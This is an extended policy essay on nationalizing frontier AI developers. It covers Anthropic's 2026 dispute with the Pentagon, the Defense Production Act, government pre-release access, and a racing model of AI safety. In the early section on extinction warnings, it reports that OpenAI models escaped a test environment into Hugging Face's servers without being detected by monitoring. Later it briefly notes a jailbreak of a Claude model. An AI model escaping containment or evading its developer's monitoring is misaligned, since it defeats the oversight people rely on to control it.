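Others see claims about superintelligent AI as a sales pitch. Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe artificial general intelligence as the story the companies tell investors. Current Affairs calls a homicidal superintelligence unlikely, at least in the near future. Rikap complains that people get caught up in whether AI is wonderful or horrible and stop asking who develops it and why. Ackerman can't tell from outside whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and suggests they may be doing both.

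A warning can be good marketing and also be true. The best evidence that the warnings aren't only marketing comes from people who lost something by giving them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Their sincerity doesn't make Hubinger's estimate right. Incidents are stronger evidence than forecasts. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't detect it. The incident showed models getting past a restriction that their developer thought would hold, though it wasn't in itself a step towards extinction.

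The journalist Garrison Lovely is a socialist who takes the warnings about extinction seriously. He also belongs to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has financed much of the research on extinction risk. In a 2024 essay for Jacobin, he blamed the danger largely on companies racing for profit, and argued that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about extinction share an opponent in the industry. If he is right, socialists don't have to choose between the two causes, and they have a reason to care about how fast AI is developed as well as the profits.

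Lovely is more cautious about remedies. In Clearer Thinking's *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024), he favours taking things out of the market where it serves people badly, and sees a case for the state to run natural monopolies such as power grids. But he thinks sudden change has more ways to go wrong than right. On government performance, he cites both the Moon landings and the failed launch of healthcare.gov, the American health insurance website. Consultants had warned that the site was at risk because officials relied on contractors and had too little expertise of their own.

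Frontier AI only partly fits the idea of a natural monopoly, an industry that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model is very expensive but serving one more customer costs little, so it is wasteful for several companies to train near-identical models, as Schneier and Nathan Sanders complain. But the companies still compete, and customers can switch between them far more easily than between power grids.

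Beliefs about extinction risk affect which kind of ownership makes sense. The public would be foolish to buy the companies at today's prices if the warnings are mostly hype. If the warnings are true, making household incomes depend on AI profits would be unwise, because the government might need to stop the companies from earning them. Despite its doubts, Current Affairs says a socialist system could impose a moratorium on activities that increase such risks.

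### The argument for a takeover, step by step

The best case for nationalization combines several of these positions. It does not need the claim that the public built AI, which matters more for deciding who gets the money.

1. Frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, or give its owners power over everyone else.
2. Private owners in competition will accept more of this risk than the public would.
3. Outside regulation can't restrain them enough.
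4. A government that owned the companies would restrain them, and voters could replace it if it didn't.
5. The government could take over without losing the people, compute and technical lead that make the companies worth having.

If all five are true, the government should probably take over.

The danger of AI is a reason to take over only a few companies. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) responds to the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who compare AI to nuclear technology and propose nationalizing parts of the industry. He accepts that the comparison partly holds for the most capable models, but not for chip factories or start-ups that build applications. He also points out that inspectors can guard uranium but can't recall models that people have already downloaded. A takeover would therefore have to concentrate on future models.

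Anthropic's weakened commitment to pause and the arithmetic of two rival companies both support the second premise, that competition makes companies less careful.

The claim that regulation can't work is much weaker. A Congress determined enough to nationalize OpenAI could instead pass a strict licensing law, so weak political will is no argument for ownership over regulation. The case for ownership needs some other advantage, most likely better information. An owner can read every test result and message, while an inspector sees only what the company has to show. Public ownership would also remove a rich lobby that works to weaken the rules each year. But public agencies lobby too, and a government may be slower to penalize its own agency than a private company.

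Much of the dispute on the left is about whether the state would show restraint. Fortunato (2026) argues in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* that no major power has yet combined democratic accountability, public control of AI and technological competitiveness. American voters can replace a president every four years, while leading models lose their value within months. Any law would also have to withstand the worst administration that might inherit it. Khanna expects public ownership to produce slower, less capable but possibly safer AI. He considers the slowness a drawback, but people who fear extinction would welcome it, as long as foreign developers slowed down too.

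### The legal route and the price

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to seize them. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had declined to grant a similar power five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. The government returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

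A president who simply ordered the seizure of OpenAI would probably lose in the same way. Ackerman calls the Defense Production Act the "lever of victory", but directing a company's production does not give the government ownership of the company. A lasting takeover would need a new law, which normally takes 60 votes under current Senate rules.

The government would also have to pay the owners, because a full takeover, unlike a tax in shares, is plainly a taking. A ban might cost much less. In 1887 the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed a brewer nothing when it outlawed alcohol and made his brewery nearly worthless. If Congress forbade anyone to train models above a certain size, the companies would have a much weaker claim to compensation than if it took their models for public use. A ban would therefore be an easier way than a takeover to reach Ackerman's goal of paying the owners nothing.

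Buying OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation would cost $852 billion, or about $2,500 per American. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5 percent, the interest would be $38 billion a year. Based on figures from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, buying all the companies his bill covers would cost $14 trillion, or about $41,000 per person, and the interest at the same rate would be $630 billion a year.

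A government that bought the companies at the market price would at first own assets worth what it paid. But that price includes the profits investors expect from rapid releases, job replacement and whatever else the government wants to restrain. The more it changed the companies' conduct, the more it would have overpaid. Waiting for a crash would solve much of this problem. If OpenAI lost 95 percent of its value, the whole company would cost $42.6 billion, which is what a 5 percent stake was worth in March.

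France carried out a compensated takeover in 1982, when President François Mitterrand's government nationalized five big industrial groups, dozens of banks and two financial holding companies. The Constitutional Council had struck down the first version of the law, partly because it paid shareholders too little, so parliament raised the price. Shareholders received interest-paying bonds worth a total of around 40 billion francs, a little over 1 percent of a year's national output. Buying OpenAI alone would cost the United States nearly 3 percent of a year's output, and buying everything Sanders's bill covers would cost more than 40 percent. A conservative government began selling the French companies back to private investors in 1986, and most were private again by the end of the century.

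### Whether the staff would stay

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would pay the companies' researchers in line with the civil service, and say that those who object can go elsewhere. The ordinary federal pay scale ends at just under $200,000 a year. A researcher who now earns $1.5 million in salary and shares would take a pay cut of about 87 percent. The government could not forbid people to resign, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce noncompete agreements.

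The 2023 revolt at OpenAI shows how fast staff can move. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and within five days he was back in charge. But those employees had a rich company ready to hire them. If a crash ruined the whole industry, rivals would have less to offer, and public-sector pay would look better than it does now. If the government took over OpenAI and Anthropic in good times, Google, Meta and xAI could hire anyone who was unhappy.

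Some people would stay for the work, especially those who joined because they feared what companies would do with AI. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic over its conduct, and others like him might prefer a public employer. But the people most willing to take the pay cut may not know how to run the largest training jobs, and losing a few dozen people who do could matter more than keeping a few thousand others.

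The government could also pay staff more. Most staff at America's national laboratories work for contractors, outside the civil-service pay scale, so the laboratory model that Schneier and Nathan Sanders recommend doesn't require the civil-service pay they propose. But Congress would then have to defend salaries several times the president's $400,000 to voters who had just paid for the company.

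## State control without ownership: Anthropic and the US government in 2026

A government can influence what an AI company does without owning it. In 2026 the US government owned no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, but it blacklisted Anthropic for limiting how the military could use its models, temporarily restricted access to one of those models, and got OpenAI to delay a model.

### The dispute over Claude

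American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Military users got looser terms than the public and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence. They still could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts.

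The two limits existed only in the contract. Once Claude was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not see what users typed, change the model or switch it off. If an officer had broken the terms, the company would probably never have known.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department's contractors and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The two threats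 are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the military six months to phase it out and threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced that no business that dealt with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the official whose memo had called Anthropic hostile, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

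Losing the contract would hardly have hurt Anthropic. Its full value would have covered about one day of the company's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors was a much greater threat. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's compute, also sell to the military, so Hegseth's announcement, read literally, could have cut Anthropic off from the chips that run Claude. Anthropic estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

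### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The law at issue before Lin in California covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the law did not let Hegseth bar contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic.

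The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. Anthropic could not alter a model it had already delivered, but it trained each new version, and the majority said the department could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deceit, not open restrictions in a contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

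The majority's point about new versions also matters for the ownership debate, because a state that holds a copy of a model's weights can use that model however it likes but still depends on the developer for the next one. A state that wants assured access for years will want some control over the developer.

Both rulings stand for now. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run for it, but it may not impose the wider boycott. Other agencies may use the model. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects them to grant the rehearing because the court has reversed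 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile, other officials wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. The National Security Agency, part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic, reportedly began using it within weeks.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

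Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Title I gives the president two powers to compel companies, which *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes. The first lets him put a defence order ahead of a company's other orders, and officials use it routinely. Applied to Claude, it would put the military's requests at the front of the queue. The second lets him make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has seldom used it since.

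A separate title of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information. President Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report large training runs and safety tests. Republicans called even that use overreach.

Hegseth seems to have had in mind the power to compel and allocate. Whether it would have worked depends on what he demanded. If he wanted the same model without the two contractual limits, he could argue he was only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could reply that it did not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so he was demanding a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the act's sweeping language slightly favours the government here. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product and training choices may count as protected speech.

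Hegseth blacklisted the company instead, and no order under the act followed. The threat was still useful to him because defying such an order is a crime, so Anthropic would probably have had to comply first and sue afterwards.

The Defense Production Act is a poor basis for a takeover. The original version let the government requisition property and facilities, but Congress let that title lapse on 30 June 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. A president could try to achieve a similar result by allocating all of Anthropic's computing capacity to the military. The company would keep its shares and staff and be paid for the work, but it would have no capacity left to serve other customers. Courts have lately been sceptical of officials who claim vast powers from vague wording, and the Supreme Court's 1952 steel ruling would also weaken the president's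 case.

An older route is the Selective Service Act, best known for military conscription. It allows requisition when a company won't prioritize orders for the armed forces, according to EBSCO's *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court*. But its drafters were thinking of factories and mines, and no court has decided whether it covers model weights.

The Defense Production Act was due to expire at the end of September 2026. In October the administration was still using it to fund energy projects, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), but that doesn't show that Congress renewed the power to compel companies.

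### Early access and delayed releases

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order under which developers can give the government access to a powerful new model for 30 days before release. Officials test the model in secret and keep the company's information confidential. The order requires no licence, and companies may decline to take part. But The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects early access and regular consultation about big launches.

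Two interventions around the same time gave them good reason to think so. One concerned Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The government had access to it temporarily restricted after learning of a possible "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, but gave no details. Amazon's cloud business reportedly issued the warning. Anthropic said the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions. The other intervention delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had accepted a Pentagon contract.

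These interventions may have made AI safer, but outsiders cannot judge whether the flaw in Fable 5 was serious. It is still unclear who in government has the authority to hold a model back, or on what grounds. The 30-day scheme is also weak in the cases that matter most, when the government's tests would delay a release, because a developer that declines can gain a month on a rival that cooperates. The tests add no delay if they overlap with the company's own.

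### How far soft nationalization has gone

Soft nationalization usually advances in steps, with national security as the reason. The table lists several controls that a government can add without taking full ownership, with a milder and a stronger form of each.

| Area | Milder control | Stronger control | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Early looks at models | Officials stationed inside companies | Voluntary 30-day access |
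| Development | Reports on large training runs | A licence or ban | Biden's 2023 reporting order, since revoked |
| Release and use | Reports on how people use a model | Government approval, or a ban on some uses | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Customers | Lists of large customers | The state as sole distributor | Hegseth's ban on contractors, which Lin struck down |
| Joint work | Single contracts | Merging a company's teams into an agency | Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA |
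| Ownership | A minority stake | Full purchase | Talks only |

Most of the American examples are fairly mild, and several would be unremarkable in another industry. Governments buy software and inspect medicines without anyone calling it nationalization. The term fits better when a company can't refuse the government without suffering more harm than it can bear. The attempted boycott meets that test, but the 2025 contract does not.

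Lists of state controls that don't require ownership usually include bans on autonomous weapons or surveillance systems. In 2026, however, the US government was trying to remove limits of this kind that Anthropic wanted to keep.

### How China steers its companies

China applies stronger versions of many of these controls. A developer must file a public chatbot with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before launch, whereas Trump's order lets American developers decline testing. Chinese state-owned companies are building large computing centres, and the current five-year plan provides for public purchases of computing services and for model evaluation. A private developer that wants chips, permits and government customers therefore has several reasons to cooperate.

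Beijing already has so much influence that it would gain little from seizing a company. A takeover could drive researchers away and weaken the competition between firms that produced good models. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider a takeover only under unusual pressure, such as a war over Taiwan or an indispensable company that resisted guidance. Even then, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing and more party officials inside the company.

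The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in military work, although an American official said in 2025 that DeepSeek had helped China's armed forces. The lack of a public dispute like Anthropic's is weak evidence either way, because a Chinese company could hardly publish its objections and take the defence ministry to court.

The Fable 5 restriction may also have helped Chinese developers abroad. A foreign business that relies on an American model now knows that Washington can interrupt its access, while nobody can cut off its access to a Chinese model whose weights it has already downloaded.

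### Who should decide on military use

People who favour public control of AI usually expect the state to restrain reckless companies. The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 episodes support that expectation, since officials were more cautious than the developers, but the Claude dispute is evidence against it. In all three cases, the government wanted dependable access for itself and tighter limits on other users. A state with those priorities could do a lot to keep dangerous models away from criminals and foreign spies. It would do nothing about the danger that the state itself might misuse AI, whether to watch its own citizens or, at worst, to hold on to power.

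Hegseth's reply is that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". This argument is serious because missile makers do not choose targets, and a supplier that withdrew in the middle of an operation could get soldiers killed. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the limits. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic had no technical means to disable it, and Amodei told the department that he did not object to the operation.

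Amodei also agreed that military decisions belong to the government. A company does not overrule the government by declining a sale. The department could have bought from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth's democratic argument justifies changing suppliers, but not trying to stop thousands of private companies from dealing with Anthropic.

A standard of "lawful" use also leaves much of the decision to the executive. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main rule on them is a Pentagon directive that the defence secretary can rewrite. Agencies can buy many kinds of personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant, and a capable model could combine those records into detailed profiles of millions of people. Anthropic argued that legislators had not written existing law with this in mind. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress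 should set the rules. That would satisfy the democratic argument better than leaving them to Hegseth, who is also unelected.

Anthropic's refusal gave the public little protection. xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work before the deadline, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Whether or not that was fair, competition can weaken a company's limits on military use, just as it weakens safety testing.

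### If the government had owned Anthropic

If Anthropic had been a government agency in February 2026, Hegseth or Trump could probably have ordered its director to drop the two limits, and fired a director who refused. The government would have had no contract to negotiate, and no independent company could have sued. Michael's friendly email became public only because Anthropic went to court. The director would also have had less freedom to object in public, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs.

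Public ownership could add congressional oversight. Legislators could question the agency's director, refuse money for particular uses, or write the two limits into the agency's founding law so that no defence secretary could remove them without Congress's approval. But Congress could also impose these limits on private suppliers by statute, and has not.

Congress also did little to check Hegseth. The law behind the California case required him to tell congressional committees why he was excluding Anthropic, and to determine that no milder measure would work. His letters did not describe any milder measures he had considered. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, objected to the Defense Production Act threat the next day, and Warren accused Trump and Hegseth of trying to "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces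 Democratic Criticism* (2026). Their party was in the minority, so they could do little more than complain. Oversight of a public AI agency would be weakest on the issues in this dispute, because surveillance and weapons programmes are usually secret.

The result would have depended partly on where in the government the agency was placed. An agency inside the Department of War would almost certainly have given in. A separate body whose leaders the president could not easily dismiss would have had a better chance of refusing. The commission in Bernie Sanders's bill is meant to be independent in this way, though one party could still end up controlling it.

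Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. If the state had owned all three companies, these employees would have been arguing against their own employer, and anyone who resigned in protest would have had far fewer other employers to move to.

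## One national project on the model of the Manhattan Project

A national project would bring the most advanced AI work into one programme that the government pays for and directs. In the disputes of 2026, by contrast, the US government put pressure on companies that stayed private and kept competing with one another. Advocates usually compare a national project to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The US Army owned that project's plants and laboratories, and contractors such as DuPont and the University of California ran them. An AI project would start differently, because private companies already own the models and most of the chips, and employ the people who know how to use them. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

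### From a recommendation to the Genesis Mission

In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 members approved the report.

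The Commission proposed two main measures. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders under the Defense Production Act. This falls well short of nationalization, because the companies' owners would keep their shares and the companies could decline the contracts. But a company that declined might be unable to buy chips, because chip makers would have to fill the priority orders first. The recommendation leaves open who would own the finished system and who would decide how to use it.

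Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AGI investment firm, had forecast something bigger. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the government will be "at the helm" and that the leading companies will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) summarises the timetable as some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner imagined something like defence contracting, with a joint venture between the companies and the government, and didn't think the state would have to buy the companies. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls this the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. That is roughly right about control, but shareholders would still collect the profits, so ownership would not be nationalized. No such merger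 had happened by early December 2026.

The government has instead built the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is different. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). It connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models so that researchers can run simulations and plan experiments. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among 24 organisations that signed cooperation agreements in December 2025. The companies supply tools and give the government no shares.

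In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects involving 342 institutions, 16 of them national laboratories, according to *US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission* (2026). Further awards in October brought the total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) put the new money for larger projects at $159 million. The headline budget is $5 billion, to which several agencies are contributing, according to Washenko's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (2026). Some of this may not be new money. There have been reports that the office of Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has diverted money from other research, but he disputes them.

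At its peak the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of a year's national output, which would be roughly $125 billion today. The Genesis Mission's whole budget is 4 percent of that. The five big American companies may spend more than six times the $125 billion on capital projects this year, so a government that wanted to outspend them would need a much larger project than the Manhattan Project.

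But the department may soon have the hardware for a more ambitious programme. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. If those chips are two and a half times as fast as H100s and run at the same 40 percent of full speed, Solstice could reach SB 53's frontier threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The next decision may come early in 2027. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) reports that the president has given a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI.

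The Commission may no longer be recommending an AGI programme. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary of the Commission's latest report, mentions security reviews of Chinese models and conditions on chip exports but no such programme. However, a summary of 30 recommendations could easily omit one.

### How a race reduces safety

The safety argument for a single project is that developers in a race skimp on precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses this as a small mathematical model.

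In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The winner is the team with the highest

score = *c* − *s*

A team's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

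Armstrong and his co-authors look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own safety level. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But it has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut just makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

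*se* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*)

with *s* capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1.

A two-team example shows why the lead matters. Say an American project has a capability of 0.9, a Chinese project has 0.6, and both know this. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. If the Americans choose a safety level of 0.5, they score 0.4. The Chinese can beat that with a safety level just under 0.2, which gives them almost a 20 percent chance of success. If enmity is 1, an American win is worth nothing to them, so they race. To prevent this, the Americans have to cut their safety level to 0.3. They then score 0.6, which the Chinese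 can't beat even with no precautions, and they win with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

If enmity is only 0.5, the Americans can keep a safety level of 0.6. The Chinese could win by dropping their own safety level just below 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to them. But an American win is also worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to them, so they have nothing to gain by cutting safety. The chance of disaster falls from 70 to 40 percent, although neither side's technology has improved.

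The table uses the model's formulas to give the average chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| What each team knows | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 80% | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 83% | 67% | 72% | 56% |
| All capabilities | 83% | 67% | 67% | 42% |

The model assumes that a winner with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and that any team willing to risk losing can achieve complete safety. Nobody has shown that either is true, so these figures should not be read as forecasts. The direction of the effects is more informative. Risk falls when enmity falls, and when skill matters more relative to cutting corners (a higher *μ*). It is lowest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble.

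Fewer teams usually means less risk, but when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, extra teams reduce the risk. With *μ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to finish first against four rivals than against one.

### What a merger changes

Suppose three American companies have capabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, China's best developer has 0.6, and everyone knows these figures. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety depends on its lead of 0.05 over the next American company, so the chance of disaster is 95 percent. If the three merge and the new project is as capable as the best of them, its nearest rival is the Chinese developer, 0.3 behind, and the chance of disaster falls to 70 percent. If pooling chips and staff added another 0.2 to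 the project's capability, the chance would fall to 50 percent. Aschenbrenner argues similarly that a healthy lead would give America room to be careful.

The merger therefore ends the race at home but not the race between countries, which it could make worse. In the table, if five teams with an enmity of 0.5 become two teams with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster when all capabilities are known stays at about 67 percent. Announcing that a programme is "racing to" AGI seems likely to increase Beijing's enmity somewhat. The model also gives every pair of teams the same enmity. American companies probably mind losing to each other less than Washington minds losing to China, in which case the merger removes the milder rivalries and keeps the worst one.

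Forethought, a research group in Oxford, reached a similarly mixed view in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). It expected a single project to reduce racing among Western companies but could not tell whether it would make the race with China better or worse. A longer lead would allow more caution, but a government programme might also push China to try harder. If Congress had funded the project to win a race, its leaders might not use their lead for safety at all.

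### China as a reason not to slow down

Rivalry with China is the most common objection to any method of slowing AI development, and politicians use it both for and against a national project. The Commission cited it as a reason for such a project, while the Republican congressman Brian Babin argues in *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026) that the race depends on smart policy, "not government control".

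Some evidence supports the worry. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese models with freely available weights perform close to the frontier and that American businesses use them widely. But it also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, an American slowdown would also slow China, since its developers would have less to copy. For example, if half of a year's Chinese progress came from copying, a one-year American pause would let China catch up by about six months. Losing six months would be bearable if the American lead were a year, but serious if it were only three months.

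The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the Commission never showed that China was racing for AGI. His article in Obsolete, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, written when the recommendation came out, says the recommendation rests on "threadbare evidence". Once a government has organised thousands of people to win a race, they may carry on even after learning that the other side isn't racing. The scientists on the original Manhattan Project feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near one. Joseph Rotblat left the project over this, but almost everyone else stayed.

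Relations between the two governments have since improved a little. In September 2026 they agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). Two months later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These agreements may reduce what the model calls enmity, but they don't limit anyone's training runs. The dispute over AI chips also remains unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

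Two other strategies avoid betting on a single project. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND recommends that the United States keep its options open, partly by developing technology to verify future agreements. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, proposes delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, while making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In the racing model, more teams and more shared knowledge would usually both increase the danger. The plan therefore depends heavily on its agreement to delay, which it backs with the threat that countries could destroy each other's compute. If the agreement broke down, many teams would be racing with very small leads.

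### Spies and saboteurs

A single project might be easier to protect from spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes the leading American developers as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has access. The government could put the project's weights in one guarded facility and vet everyone who works there. But a thief who got in would find every company's best work in one place. Vetting could also exclude many of the companies' best researchers, because they are foreign and American security clearances normally require citizenship. The Manhattan Project had guards, censors and remote sites, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Forethought was unsure whether merging would improve security overall, and that uncertainty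 seems right.

Rivals might also try to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any nuclear power would try to stop another from gaining permanent dominance through AI. The threatened power would start with spying and cyberattacks that covertly spoil training runs, and might go on to bomb data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On their account, an open American bid for superintelligence would invite such sabotage, and a huge desert complex would be easy to find.

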